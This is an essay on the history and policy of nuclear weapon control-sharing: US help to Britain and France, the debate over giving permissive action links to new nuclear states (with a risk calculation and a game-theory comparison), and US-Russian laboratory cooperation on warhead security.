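On 3 July 1958, the day after Eisenhower signed the amendment, the United States and Britain concluded the Mutual Defence Agreement. It let the two countries exchange secret data on weapon design, and a 1959 amendment to the agreement added nuclear material and non-nuclear weapon parts. The agreement is still in force, and the exchange runs through joint working groups of specialists, known as JOWOGs, and a procedure called Exchanges of Information by Visit and Report, both mentioned in BASIC's *Nuclear futures* (2018).

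American help to Britain went beyond sharing documents. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, signed a memorandum that let the Atomic Energy Commission give Britain space in American underground tests of the effects of nuclear explosions, but a committee in Washington was to decide whether British staff could attend future tests.

Britain is therefore the one country to which the United States could lawfully have supplied PALs from the start, but the Congressional Research Service notes that proposals to share them between the two countries reportedly met with no interest. British practice fits this. Until the Royal Air Force retired its last nuclear bombs in 1998, their main protection against unauthorized arming was a cylindrical key much like a bicycle lock's. British missile submarines can fire without a code from London, and the Royal Navy has long relied on its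 crews' discipline and a rule that no one person can launch alone.

### France and the safety talks

France was the harder case because it was a more distant ally. The United States and France had a 1961 agreement that covered military planning, training, protection against nuclear effects and the operation of delivery systems, but not weapon design. President Kennedy asked Congress in September of that year, during the Berlin crisis, to act unusually fast on the agreement. Witnesses from the State Department, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission testified at the congressional hearings. The United States suspended the arrangement in 1966, after President de Gaulle withdrew French forces from NATO's military command.

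Nixon decided to help. The French force existed and was not going away, so he thought the United States might as well have a stake in it. In the spring of 1971 he approved two programs, and Kissinger (1971), in *Military Cooperation with France, NSDM's 103 and 104*, reminded the secretaries of state and defense to keep them secret and to prepare a line to take if they leaked. They had already leaked a little. Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *Follow-up on Military Cooperation with France*, told Kissinger that word of the offer of computers and missile help had reached the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the panel of senators and representatives that oversaw the Act. (A declassified history of weapon custody, which the Nautilus Institute (2015) has published, has a chapter on the committee called "Watch Dog".)

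One of the programs covered nuclear safety. In November 1971 John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research and a former director of the Livermore weapon laboratory, wrote to Jean Blancard, who ran French armaments, listing procedures and systems that American and French specialists could discuss. The secretary of state cabled the text to Paris in Rogers (1971), *Military Relations with France*. Foster ruled out anything classified as Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data.

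The administration also told Congress about these talks. The Joint Committee held a hearing, where members asked who had proposed the talks, how the Soviet Union would view them and what the Americans could share. Most members were in favor. The only exception Eliot (1971) names in *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy Hearings on Projected Nuclear Safety Talks* is Senator Stuart Symington.

By the following spring the limit sounded a little looser. Handyside (1972), in *Status Report on Proposed Nuclear Safety Talks with the French*, told a British diplomat that the talks would include no Restricted Data "that the French do not already have", in the words of the archive's summary. This may just be how one diplomat explained the limit to another. Read literally, though, it is a different rule, because information remains Restricted Data even if a foreign laboratory works it out independently.

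After two rounds of talks, the American team thought French safety practice was as good as its own, according to Spiers (1973), in *US – French Military Cooperation*. These documents show expert advice on safety procedures and systems, in talks from which Foster had excluded both legal categories of secret weapon data. None of them shows an American lock going into a French warhead, although later accounts sometimes count France among the countries that received American PAL technology.

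### Negative guidance

France most wanted help with warhead design. The Americans responded with negative guidance, which means telling foreign scientists whether they are on the wrong track without giving them a design.

The fullest account of how officials saw the legal barriers is a meeting record that Kissinger's deputy, Brent Scowcroft (1973), sent him, titled *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs*. On 24 September 1973, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger met his French counterpart, Robert Galley, to discuss six areas of possible cooperation. Schlesinger saw no great difficulty with four of them, including help with underground testing. Cooperation on missiles with multiple warheads needed the President's approval. "Negative guidance" on nuclear warheads raised a legal question, and Schlesinger read out the passage of the Atomic Energy Act on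 contributions to mutual defense.

Galley said his designers were considering three approaches to the primary, the first stage of a thermonuclear warhead, and wanted to know which to pursue. He said France would not have asked how to design a warhead if it had never designed one, but under these circumstances it hoped for advice. It was ready to show the Americans all its atomic data in return for negative advice.

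The procedure would then have gone roughly like this. French scientists explain a design and their reasons for it to an American who has seen hundreds of tests. When he knows from some of those tests that the idea will fail, he says that he would not spend more time on it, and the French drop it and come back with another. The American never draws anything or describes an American weapon.

The adviser needs to reveal very little, since two yes-or-no answers are enough to choose among three approaches. But the method is hard to contain, because twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from a million. A patient questioner can get most of the way to a design even if the adviser only ever says no.

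Schlesinger thought the United States could probably give negative guidance "without running into the legal issue", but called it a delicate matter. His department was uneasy about proceeding without a formal presidential determination. Scowcroft told Kissinger that Schlesinger would wait for word from him, and that the French had asked for another meeting in October solely to discuss warheads. Kissinger ticked the option to talk to Schlesinger personally.

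As far as outsiders can tell, the United States did give France the guidance. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, writes in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that declassified American papers confirm the procedure, which former President Giscard d'Estaing had mentioned in his 1991 memoirs. American scientists later tried the same approach with Russian colleagues. The guidance to France concerned warheads, and nothing in these records suggests that anyone used the approach for locks.

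### Did it respect the law?

The public learned of the help to France in May 1989, when Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, published "The Covert French Connection" in *Foreign Policy*. Based on interviews with former officials, he reported that the United States had been helping France with missiles and warhead technology since 1973. Documents released in 2011 show that the program began earlier (History News Network, 2011). Ullman thought the help had strengthened NATO but that it "almost certainly has violated U.S. law", because he read the 1958 amendment as implicitly limiting this sort of cooperation to Britain.

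The first Bush administration confirmed the cooperation and rejected the charge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, officials insisted that all of it had complied with the Act and that the program was confidential, not covert. The Pentagon said technicians had met several times a year since 1972 under the 1961 agreement.

That defense works for much of the program. The 1961 agreement covered delivery systems, which could include much of the missile help. Foster had excluded Restricted Data from the safety talks, and the Joint Committee knew about them. Ullman conceded that much of the technology was unclassified and that the exchanges mostly avoided weapon design, whereas the United States and Britain routinely shared designs.

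The 1961 agreement did not cover negative guidance on warheads, so that guidance can be defended only by arguing that a "no" is not Restricted Data. This is hard to reconcile with the definition, which covers all data about weapon design, whatever form it takes. It is also hard to reconcile with why the French wanted the guidance. Scowcroft described it as the help that would save them the most time and money, and advice can save years of work on a warhead only by conveying information about warheads.

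A lawful route was also available. By 1973 France had been testing and deploying nuclear weapons for years and could surely have met the "substantial progress" test. Nixon could have determined that France was contributing to mutual defense and sent Congress an agreement. That argument might have been awkward to make about a country outside NATO's military command, and it would have been public, which neither government wanted. Schlesinger said that only one American office would keep a file on the program. Galley promised that there would be no written trace of the help. The Dutch magazine De Gids (1989) complained, with some justice, that the two governments had for years kept the matter secret from parliament and the public.

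Tertrais thinks Washington may on some issues have violated the spirit of the Act, "if not at times the letter". The evidence suggests that it did violate the spirit and probably the letter too. Congress had reserved the right to review any deal to share weapon design data, and negative guidance shared some of that data without such a review. Whether anyone broke the law depends on what the Americans said in the meetings, and Galley's promise about written traces seems to have been kept.

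In 1985 the United States and France amended their 1961 agreement to cover secret information on the "safety, security and reliability" of nuclear activities and installations, and they updated it in 1996. In Tertrais's view, the 1985 amendment brought the cooperation into line with American law. PALs would easily count as a security matter, so the United States has had a much clearer legal basis for discussing them with France since then, though it is not publicly known whether it has ever done so.

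## The arguments for and against helping every nuclear-armed state

The United States decided separately whether to help Britain and France, and both were allies. In the early 1980s a few American analysts began to ask whether it should help any nuclear-armed state control its weapons, including states it disliked and had tried to keep from getting the bomb. If the basic case for sharing is right, the danger of an accident or an unauthorized launch should matter more than friendship, and a hostile state with a new arsenal might need help the most.

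### How the debate developed

Lewis Dunn's 1982 book *Controlling the Bomb* was partly about how the United States should respond to countries that acquired nuclear weapons despite its efforts, including possibly by helping them control the weapons. In 1987 Peter Stein and the political scientist Peter Feaver published *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, a study of how the American permissive action link (PAL) had evolved. The study made it easier for outsiders to discuss what sharing a PAL would involve.

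Dan Caldwell explicitly proposed that year that the United States share PALs with other nuclear-armed states, in the *Survival* article that reconstructed the disclosures to Moscow. In 1989 he and the physicist Peter Zimmerman again presented PALs as a way to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Kennedy's officials explained locks to Moscow two months after the Cuban missile crisis, which makes it hard to argue that any other state is too hostile to be told about them. But Moscow received only ideas, so this precedent gives much less support to a proposal to supply hardware.

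When the Cold War ended, attention moved to new and undeclared arsenals. Very little was public about how states controlled these weapons, so Feaver worked from general principles in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992). He expected two pressures, which a state can easily face at once, to shape a new arsenal. Fear of a sudden enemy attack favors delegating control, while leaders' distrust of their own officers favors centralizing it.

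Gregory Giles wrote in 1993 about safeguarding undeclared arsenals, then mainly those of India, Pakistan and Israel. A government that denies having nuclear weapons cannot easily ask other countries how to store them. Steven Miller examined assistance to new nuclear states in a chapter of *New Nuclear Nations*, published the same year. In *No PALs For Paks* (2007), the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis singled out Giles's and Caldwell's articles as the best arguments for sharing.

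American officers also took up the idea after Congress told military colleges to study proliferation. In *Safety, Security, and Stability*, Collins, Durham-Ruiz and colleagues (1995) proposed packages of control measures for India, Pakistan and Israel. In *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age*, Frketic, Harrison and colleagues (1996) complained that many experts had concluded in favor of cooperation without proposing a policy. They proposed technical help, training and advice on command, through channels ranging from contacts between laboratories to an open press release. By 2000 the idea was respectable enough that the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons and Ballistic Missile Proliferation in India and Pakistan* listed technical assistance as one of four broad American options in South Asia, alongside more pressure, more incentives and continuing existing policy.

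Harold Agnew made the broadest case for helping. He had been on the inspection tour of allied bases around 1960 and later directed the Los Alamos weapon laboratory. In 2007 he told the *New York Times* that anyone who joined the nuclear club should get help with locks, and he named India, Pakistan, China and Iran. He wanted to ensure that the people handling a weapon could not use it without authority. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so he evidently did not think a state had to be friendly, or its program welcome, to deserve help. He also dismissed the lawyers' objection that the technology was secret, though the secrecy rules would still have bound any official who agreed with him.

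Supporters also argued that the United States bore some responsibility for the danger of unsafe arsenals, an argument that had not been needed to justify the earlier disclosures to Moscow. According to Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, the international effort to deny states the materials for a bomb makes those that persist more likely to build unsafe arsenals. Frketic and colleagues add that economic sanctions can make this worse by straining the budget that pays for safety, and that an attack on an arsenal might itself set off a weapon.

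### Does help reward states that acquire the bomb?

Collins and colleagues ask whether it is hypocritical to preach nonproliferation and then help the states that ignored it. They answer that the alternative might be a catastrophic accident or a warhead in the hands of terrorists. Frketic and colleagues argue that the prospect of help would not lead a state to build nuclear weapons, because a nuclear program takes an enormous investment and a government commits to one long before anybody offers to make the weapons safer.

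That reply is mostly convincing, though the expectation of help might still affect a close decision if a government hesitates partly because it fears its own accidents. The bigger problem is that help could confer status. Frketic and colleagues concede that states seek the bomb partly for prestige, and they want help to be arranged so that it adds none. That is easy with a public speech, which is addressed to everyone, but nearly impossible with a signed agreement and a visit from American weapon designers, because the recipient's newspapers would treat these as recognition.

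Timing also matters, because states that have nuclear weapons may still give them up. Collins and colleagues assumed that such states would keep them, and in 1995 they counted Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as members of the nuclear club. By the end of 1996 all three had sent the last Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia. South Africa had already dismantled its own bombs. If the United States had tried to make those arsenals safe to keep, it might have weakened the case for giving them up. Frketic and colleagues try to avoid this problem by reserving help for states that already have weapons, and only after the existing options have failed. But officials rarely agree on when a policy has failed, and those running it are likely to be the last to acknowledge its failure.

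### The readiness effect

Opponents of the disclosures to Moscow feared that better locks would lead to higher alert levels, and the same concern applies to other states. Frketic and colleagues call this tradeoff between safety and readiness the most widely recognized drawback of assistance.

A lock could increase the overall risk of unauthorized use if it led a state to keep its weapons ready much more often. Suppose a state keeps its weapons ready for 5 percent of the year, or about 18 days, and each ready day carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of unauthorized use. The yearly risk is then about 18 in 10,000. A lock that cuts the daily risk by 90 percent lowers this to about 1.8 in 10,000 if the state does not change its behavior. But if the lock makes leaders confident enough to keep the weapons ready for 60 percent of the year, or 219 days, the yearly risk becomes about 22 in 10,000, which is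 1.2 times the risk before the lock.

In general:

new risk ÷ old risk = (1 − the share of daily risk the lock removes) × (new ready days ÷ old ready days)

If a lock removes 90 percent of the daily risk, total risk rises only when the number of ready days increases more than tenfold. A state whose weapons are ready 5 percent of the time would reach that threshold if they became ready for half the year. A state whose weapons are already ready for half the year can at most double its ready days, so any lock that removes more than half of the daily risk will make it safer. The objection is therefore strongest for states that keep their weapons in storage. These are often states with small, new arsenals, which supporters most wanted to help.

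However, the calculation assumes that the lock causes the whole increase in readiness. If the state was going to keep its weapons ready for 60 percent of the year anyway, the risk of unauthorized use would have risen to 12 times its old level without a lock, compared with 1.2 times with one. The Soviet Union was in roughly this situation later in the 1960s. Before offering a lock, a government would have to judge how much of any future readiness the lock would cause, usually with little evidence.

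A lock also does not prevent authorized use. A leader who believes a false warning and orders a strike has the code or can get it. Suppose that before the lock, half the total risk came from unauthorized use and half from mistaken orders, and that both rise in proportion to the number of ready days. In the example above, the total risk would rise to 6.6 times its old level, and even a perfect lock would leave it at 6 times. The assumption about mistaken orders may be too pessimistic, because dispersed weapons are harder to destroy and their owner has less reason to fire at the first alarm. But locks cannot be relied on to make a leader calmer, and a confident leader may also take more risks. After India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil mountains in 1999, President Clinton's senior arms control adviser suggested that Pakistan may have felt its nuclear weapons made a conventional conflict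 safer to start.

Even the protection against unauthorized use is temporary. An article in War on the Rocks notes that American safeguards concentrate on the period before the President authorizes use, and argues that the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike, when the codes for some weapons have already been released.

One reply is to choose help that suits weapons kept at low readiness. A supplier can offer storage vaults, vetting of staff and advice on keeping weapons de-mated, with the warhead separate from its missile or aircraft. Collins and colleagues include this separation among their security measures. This reply is sensible but does not remove the problem. Frketic and colleagues expect ordinary safety features to have the same effect as locks, and they are probably right, since an army will be more willing to drive a warhead around if it knows that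 a crash will not set it off. The supplier also cannot stop the recipient from taking the weapons out of the vault.

### Secrets on both sides

Critics also worry that a recipient could learn how American warheads work, or how to defeat their locks. Lewis quotes a newspaper account in which American officials gave the first concern as a reason for withholding locks from both China and Pakistan.

The wiring details of a weapon's lock are worth protecting, because they can affect how long a thief needs to get around it. Cryptographers usually reply that a well-designed lock should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the code. That principle works against someone guessing the code, but less well against someone who has stolen the weapon and can take it apart. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* points out that PALs have only ever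 been meant to delay use. A thief with enough time and skill might still get around even a modern one.

Knowing how a lock works in general gives a thief almost no help in defeating one. The United States could therefore describe what a lock has to do and let the recipient design its own, or it could share an early type that it no longer uses. Either approach would protect most of the secrets but leave the recipient with a weaker lock. A designer who has never tried to break a lock may also overestimate how good it is.

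The recipient has secrets to protect too. Frketic and colleagues expect a hostile state to suspect that the United States wants information about its arsenal, or even the power to stop its weapons from working. Supporters of sharing have given such a state good grounds to suspect this and to refuse help. Collins and colleagues list "influence and intelligence" among their reasons for helping, and Frketic and colleagues want assistance to give the United States more control over nuclear programs around the world.

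A rival is unlikely to let American engineers inside its warheads, which is a serious weakness in the case for supplying hardware. Public information avoids this problem because the recipient can use it without admitting anything.

### Is help needed where one leader controls everything?

One argument against helping every nuclear-armed state is that some recipients would not need American help because they already control their weapons adequately. Many nuclear-armed states have highly centralized governments, and a dictator who fears a coup already has reason not to trust his generals with nuclear weapons. He may already keep warheads in a few guarded sites, divide responsibility between rival services and have the guards watched. The Nautilus Institute notes that smaller nuclear powers have many simpler controls available, including rules that require several people to act together.

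A decree that only the leader may order a launch does not stop a crew with an unlocked missile from launching it. Separate storage does, as long as the leader is willing to keep the weapons there. In a crisis he may send them out to protect them from attack, and he then has to rely on the crews' loyalty. Feaver's two pressures are strongest then, because the leader both distrusts his officers and fears losing the weapons before he can use them.

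So the objection is a better argument for being selective about help than for refusing it altogether. Where control is centralized and weapons stay in storage, a lock supplied by another state would add little in peacetime and might encourage the leader to disperse the weapons. Advice on keeping control of weapons in a crisis could be more useful, but it would also show the state how to disperse them with confidence, which brings back the readiness effect.

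### The political cost

Frketic and colleagues argue that any proposal must have domestic support. Congress funded the main American program for former Soviet weapons as a way to dismantle an old enemy's arsenal. It is harder to win support for helping a state keep its arsenal more safely. Such help also creates expectations, so a later government that spends less on it may look hostile even if it is only saving money.

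Neighbors will object too. Frketic and colleagues expect that Japan and South Korea might see American help for North Korea as a hostile act. Help for Pakistan would similarly affect American relations with India. Offering the same help to both rivals could reduce these objections, and Collins and colleagues designed a joint set of measures for India and Pakistan. Rivals may refuse to take part together, but neither could complain that the United States had secretly favored the other.

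Assistance may still be a good idea despite these objections. It costs little compared with a war or an arms race, and an accidental nuclear explosion would badly harm neighboring countries. But voters notice when a president helps an enemy, and they can't tell whether that help prevented an accident. Political risk is therefore a better guide to whether a government will help than to whether it should.

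### When to condemn, strike or assist

Frketic and colleagues compare the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they both cooperated than if they both refused. The comparison is loose because a government that fears a rival's accidents may want to help even if it gets nothing in return.

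Feaver and Emerson Niou, also a political scientist, built a set of models that fits better. The players are the United States and a state that is acquiring nuclear weapons, the proliferator. The United States can condemn the program and keep pressing the state to give it up, strike it, or concede the nonproliferation goal and help make the arsenal safer. The proliferator decides whether to go on and deploy its weapons. Which American option is best depends on three factors:

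- American preferences. A purist cares most about preventing proliferation, and a pragmatist is readier to accept a new arsenal if it is safe.
- The type of proliferator. It can be large or small, friendly or hostile, and more or less willing to take risks.
- The phase of the program. It may have no weapon yet, a weapon it has not deployed, a deployment under way, or a fully deployed force.

A simplified version, with invented figures rather than Feaver and Niou's own, shows how these factors interact. Suppose that a purist counts the mere existence of a new arsenal as 100 points of harm to the United States, and a pragmatist counts it as 20. Accidents and unauthorized use add an expected 30 points, or 10 if the United States helps. Help also raises by 20 percentage points the chance that one more state will get the bomb, which adds an expected 20 points for the purist and 4 for the pragmatist.

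Help never ends the proliferator's program. Before the proliferator has a weapon, condemnation has a 50 percent chance of ending the program, and a strike has a 90 percent chance but carries a 30-point penalty in itself. Once the proliferator has fully deployed its weapons, condemnation works only 5 percent of the time. A strike then works half the time, and its penalty rises to 200 points because the proliferator can retaliate.

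For a purist facing a state without a weapon, condemnation carries a penalty of 65 points (half of 130). A strike carries a penalty of 43 (30 plus a tenth of 130), and help carries a penalty of 130 (100 + 10 + 20). The same method gives the other rows.

| Situation | Condemn | Strike | Assist | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatist, no weapon yet | 25 | 35 | 34 | Condemn |
| Purist, no weapon yet | 65 | 43 | 130 | Strike |
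| Pragmatist, full deployment | 47.5 | 225 | 34 | Assist |
| Purist, full deployment | 123.5 | 265 | 130 | Condemn |

Assistance is the best option only when the proliferator is unlikely to give up its weapons and the United States cares more about the danger the arsenal poses than about its existence. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a foreign arsenal and still disagree about helping, because one is a purist and the other a pragmatist. The figures also vary with the type of proliferator. For example, attacking a large state would bring heavier losses, and Washington worries less about a friendly state's arsenal.

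Feaver and Niou analyze a small enemy such as North Korea as a signaling game, in which players have private information and try to influence what the other believes. North Korea would most like the United States never to attack, whatever type of government the United States has. The United States would most like North Korea never to deploy, whatever North Korea's type. Each tries to bring about the outcome it prefers, so even a pragmatic American government has a reason to look like a purist early on, since North Korea would learn from an offer of help that it can safely deploy. If the United States promised help to every state that acquires nuclear weapons, as Agnew wanted, it would reveal its pragmatism in advance.

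The approach assumes that the United States has one consistent set of preferences, although American officials have disagreed about sharing since 1962. It also treats assistance as giving up on nonproliferation. Frketic and colleagues reject this, and want to help a state control its weapons now while still pressing it to give them up later. Both views can be partly right. A government can say it is pursuing both goals, but the recipient may reasonably conclude that the government has accepted the arsenal.

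The invented numbers also depend on the recipient accepting help and not changing its readiness. If help instead raised the expected loss from accidents and unauthorized use to 1.2 times its old level, as in the earlier example, that loss would be 36 points instead of 10. The pragmatist would then lose 60 points by assisting after full deployment, and condemnation would again be the better choice.

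### North Korea as a test

Feaver and Niou used North Korea as an example when the United States had recently considered attacking its nuclear facilities. North Korea has since moved through the phases of their model, first testing a nuclear device in 2006 and now having nuclear-capable missiles in service. The Belfer Center at Harvard says its arsenal is still growing and its threats of preemptive use have not let up. A strike would now risk nuclear retaliation, and decades of condemnation have failed, so under the model an American pragmatist has a strong reason to consider helping.

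North Korea's September 2022 law on nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un the power to make all decisions about nuclear weapons, assisted by a command whose members he appoints. It requires the forces to be ready to carry out a launch order immediately. If an enemy attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan made in advance. State media have since reported drills of a nuclear command system that they call the "nuclear trigger". None of this shows whether the warheads have locks, or how many North Korea keeps apart from their missiles in peacetime.

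This law's provision for an automatic strike weakens the objection that help is unnecessary. Kim has every reason to stop a general from firing without him, and the power to punish anyone who tries. But if Kim is dead or cut off, another person or a machine must be able to start the launch. An American-style lock could hold the weapons safe until then, but North Korea would have to distribute the codes in advance or build a way around the lock. The lock would therefore give the least protection in a crisis where a mistaken report of Kim's death could start a nuclear war.

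It is harder to judge how locks would affect the readiness of North Korea's weapons. North Korea has already committed to high readiness in law, so locks might not change much. But if many warheads are still in storage, better locks could make Kim more comfortable sending short-range weapons to front-line units. The United States would need to know whether they are in storage before it supplied anything, and North Korea is unlikely to tell it.

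Kim would also be foolish to accept an American lock. South Korea openly plans to strike the North's leadership in a war, and the automatic launch provision looks designed to deter such a strike. A foreign component that might disable the weapons would undermine that deterrent. If North Korea wants outside help, it could turn to Russia, which the American Foreign Policy Council (2026), a Washington think tank, reports is assisting its nuclear build-up. Russia has long experience of controlling nuclear weapons and would arouse less suspicion, but it may not have offered any help with use control.

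The reward objection is also strongest for North Korea. North Korea wants other countries to accept it as a nuclear-armed state, and formal American help with its warheads would come close to doing so. South Koreans, many of whom already favor an independent bomb, would notice. Frketic and colleagues did not claim that their proposal suited the new nuclear states of their day, and North Korea shows why that caution was sensible.

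Even so, the United States can publish more about how to prevent a false report from triggering a launch plan. North Korean officers could read this material without admitting that they needed it. The two governments could also agree to notify each other of nuclear accidents, as Washington and Moscow did in 1971. Neither measure would require giving the other country's engineers access to warheads.

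## Joint work with Russia on warhead security, 1988 to the present

American and Soviet nuclear warhead designers had no direct contact for most of the Cold War. They began working together in 1988, and by about 2000 they were testing each other's alarm systems for warhead containers. The United States gave Russia far more help in these years than it had given the Soviet Union in 1961–1963. It supplied a great deal of equipment, and its weapon engineers traded advice with Russian ones for more than a decade. But none of the equipment was installed inside warheads, and there is no evidence that Russia received an American permissive action link (PAL) or the design for one.

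### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they did not ratify it until 1990. One obstacle was how each side would measure the other's explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan on 14 September, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Timeline*.

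One method of measuring an explosion's yield used a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing shows how large the explosion was. Soviet scientists worried that the cable would also pick up electromagnetic signals that could reveal secrets about the bomb. In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), Evgeny Avrorin, a leading scientist at the weapon institute in Snezhinsk, recalls that at first they could hardly explain the worry without disclosing something secret. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which wasn't needed to measure the yield. In their later work on warheads, engineers likewise worked out what information a job required and withheld the rest.

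In February 1992 the heads of the two main Russian weapon institutes visited Livermore and Los Alamos, whose directors returned the visit two weeks later. Sandia, which engineers the locks on American nuclear weapons, turned down its invitation because it had come late and Sandia thought the trip too politically risky.

### What the Nunn–Lugar program supplied

By then the Soviet Union no longer existed. An attempted coup in August 1991 had raised doubts about who controlled its nuclear weapons, and after the breakup in December the weapons were in several new countries. Bunn (2012), in *Beyond Crises*, repeats an account of soldiers who cut a trench in a runway with cannon fire to scare off a crowd so they could fly nuclear weapons out.

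The basic case for sharing is that a rival could mistake an accident or unauthorized launch for an attack. In 1991, the more pressing fear was that somebody would steal or sell a weapon. Olga Vorontsova, who worked at the weapon institute in Sarov, says Russian specialists had two worries of their own. Arms reductions meant moving many more warheads, which made transport accidents more likely, and Russia now had to consider that a terrorist might be among its own staff, which she says was unthinkable in Soviet times.

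Congress responded with the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, usually called Nunn–Lugar after its Senate sponsors. President George H. W. Bush signed it into law on 12 December 1991. Russia Matters (2017) calls the risks he and Boris Yeltsin took "almost implausible", since the United States was now paying institutions that had targeted it with nuclear weapons.

Much of the equipment was simple. The Congressional Research Service lists storage containers, bullet-proof blankets, secure railcars and a plutonium storage facility at Mayak in the Urals. Guarded sites first got window bars, blast-proof doors and fences, then sensors, cameras and entry controls. The Energy Department also gave guards ordinary blankets after its officials found that the guards were leaving their posts to collect firewood.

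The bullet-proof blankets were Kevlar covers to protect warheads. A photograph in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons* shows an engineer at a Sandia firing range in May 1992, showing a Russian delegation where a blanket had stopped a bullet. The blankets work whatever the warhead contains, so the Russians did not have to reveal anything about their warheads' design.

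Containers required slightly more information. To design one for pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, American engineers had to know roughly how big Russian pits were and how much heat they gave off. Jerry Freedman of Sandia remembers these as delicate questions. Rady Ilkaev, the main Russian contact for the project, handled them by determining which facts the designers needed. Questions about the wiring of an arming circuit would have been much more delicate.

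This equipment also carried little risk of the readiness effect. The Congressional Research Service notes that the program's measures for guarding warheads in storage and transit applied to weapons that Russia had taken out of service. The United States later also paid for security at bases of Russia's active forces, but Russia already kept many missiles ready to fire, and better base security gave it little reason to ready more.

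### From seminars to a formal agreement

Nunn–Lugar was mainly an aid program, and some of the engineers wanted a proper technical exchange. In December 1992, on the sidelines of a meeting about storage, Russian visitors to Los Alamos asked to discuss dismantling warheads. Washington was slow to respond, so Sandia started its own program of seminars with the other American weapon laboratories, with the State Department's approval. Roger Hagengruber, a Sandia vice president, set aside $1 million to coordinate contacts and start joint projects.

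Six Americans met about 30 Russians in Yekaterinburg in July 1993 and agreed to hold workshops on risk assessment and transport security. They also wanted a shared glossary, which would help because Russian normally uses one word, *bezopasnost*, for both safety and security. By the end of September the laboratories had 40 projects under way, worth $500,000 in total.

The two governments put the work on a formal footing with the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which they signed on 16 December 1994. It took effect the following June. The U.S. and Russian governments' *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994) allowed cooperation on three subjects:

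- the safety and security of warheads and their materials during dismantlement;
- technology to protect warheads and their components "through external means";
- what published material gives away about warhead design, and what the two governments should allow into print.

Article 6 limited the exchange to unclassified information. Either side could mark an unclassified document as sensitive, and the recipient then had to restrict it to the people who needed it and keep it from other countries. Vorontsova describes three resulting categories: information the two sides could never exchange, information for American and Russian specialists only, and information anyone could have. Most of the exchange dealt with the second category. A report on the weak points of a storage alarm would fit there, because it contains no warhead secrets but would help a thief.

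A steering committee ran the exchange. Its members came from the American energy and defense departments and from the two corresponding Russian ministries, and it decided by consensus, so any one of the four could block a project. Under it, the laboratories worked in pairs:

| American laboratory | Russian institute | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | VNIIEF, in Sarov | Safety and security during dismantlement |
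| Sandia | VNIIA, in Moscow | Protection through external means |
| Livermore | VNIITF, in Snezhinsk | Sensitive information and emergency response |

The committee was designed to work slowly, but an exchange that either defense ministry distrusted would not have lasted long. Rodion Voznyuk of VNIITF thinks the early workshops mattered because they also helped build trust, by showing Russian security officials that scientists could talk without breaking the rules.

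### What the engineers discussed, and what they avoided

The engineers discussed lightning, wildfires near nuclear sites, the handling of damaged weapons and insider threats. Their discussions came closest to the internal parts of a warhead at a workshop in Sarov in June 2000. Taking a warhead apart is dangerous partly because the high explosive can stick to other components. Livermore specialists explained how they dissolved the explosive with dimethyl sulfoxide, an industrial solvent, and the Russians announced that the United States "has given us a gift".

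That was real help with the contents of a warhead, but for destroying one rather than controlling its use. It was also help between equals, and John Ruminer of Los Alamos, who led the American delegation, came away confident that Russian safety procedures for dismantlement were as rigorous as American ones.

Warhead design was off limits. In 1996 the two countries added a parallel program of scientific exchanges. Its guidelines were that scientists should keep to unclassified topics and avoid direct applications to warheads, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Historical Overview of Lab-to-Lab Interactions* (2023). Before Arkady Brish of VNIIA lectured in the United States, Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian atomic energy minister, similarly told him he could discuss broad approaches but not details.

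Some proposals failed because they required discussing specifics. Voznyuk recalls that the authorities rejected joint computer modeling of dismantlement and work on "transparency", meaning ways to show the other side that a warhead had been taken apart. In such areas, he says, "you have to get specific". On the American side, export rules prohibited the transfer of modern high-speed computers that the Russians believed the United States had promised them, and this soured relations for years.

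The participants' accounts do not mention negative guidance, the method American officials had discussed with France, so it is unclear whether the Americans used it with the Russians.

### TOBOS

The best-documented joint project dealt with the difficulty of checking a warhead inside a closed container. A guard cannot see whether the warhead is in good condition or whether anyone has touched it, and opening the container to check by hand creates risks of its own.

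VNIIA and other Russian organizations designed an electronic alternative, the Automated Monitoring and Inventory System (AMIS), which tracks the condition of a warhead in its container. Such systems usually include tamper-indicating devices, which show whether someone has opened or disturbed a container. Under the exchange, VNIIA tested fiber-optic sensors, which can detect this kind of tampering. Light runs through a fiber looped around the lid, and the signal changes if anyone cuts or moves the fiber.

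Sandia was developing a similar system, called T-1, at the same time. Sandia and the Russian laboratory VNIIA swapped finished units and tested each other's system. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA reports that both systems worked and did much the same things.

This arrangement let each side learn from the other without handing over its software. A tester can find faults in a system without its code by chilling the container, cutting a wire or disconnecting the power, and seeing whether the alarm goes off. If it doesn't, the tester can report the failure and leave the designers to find the cause. Nothing in the participants' accounts suggests that Sandia gave VNIIA its code, or that the Russians copied T-1. Russia also got equipment designed by its own engineers, so its officers had less reason to fear that the Americans had hidden something in it.

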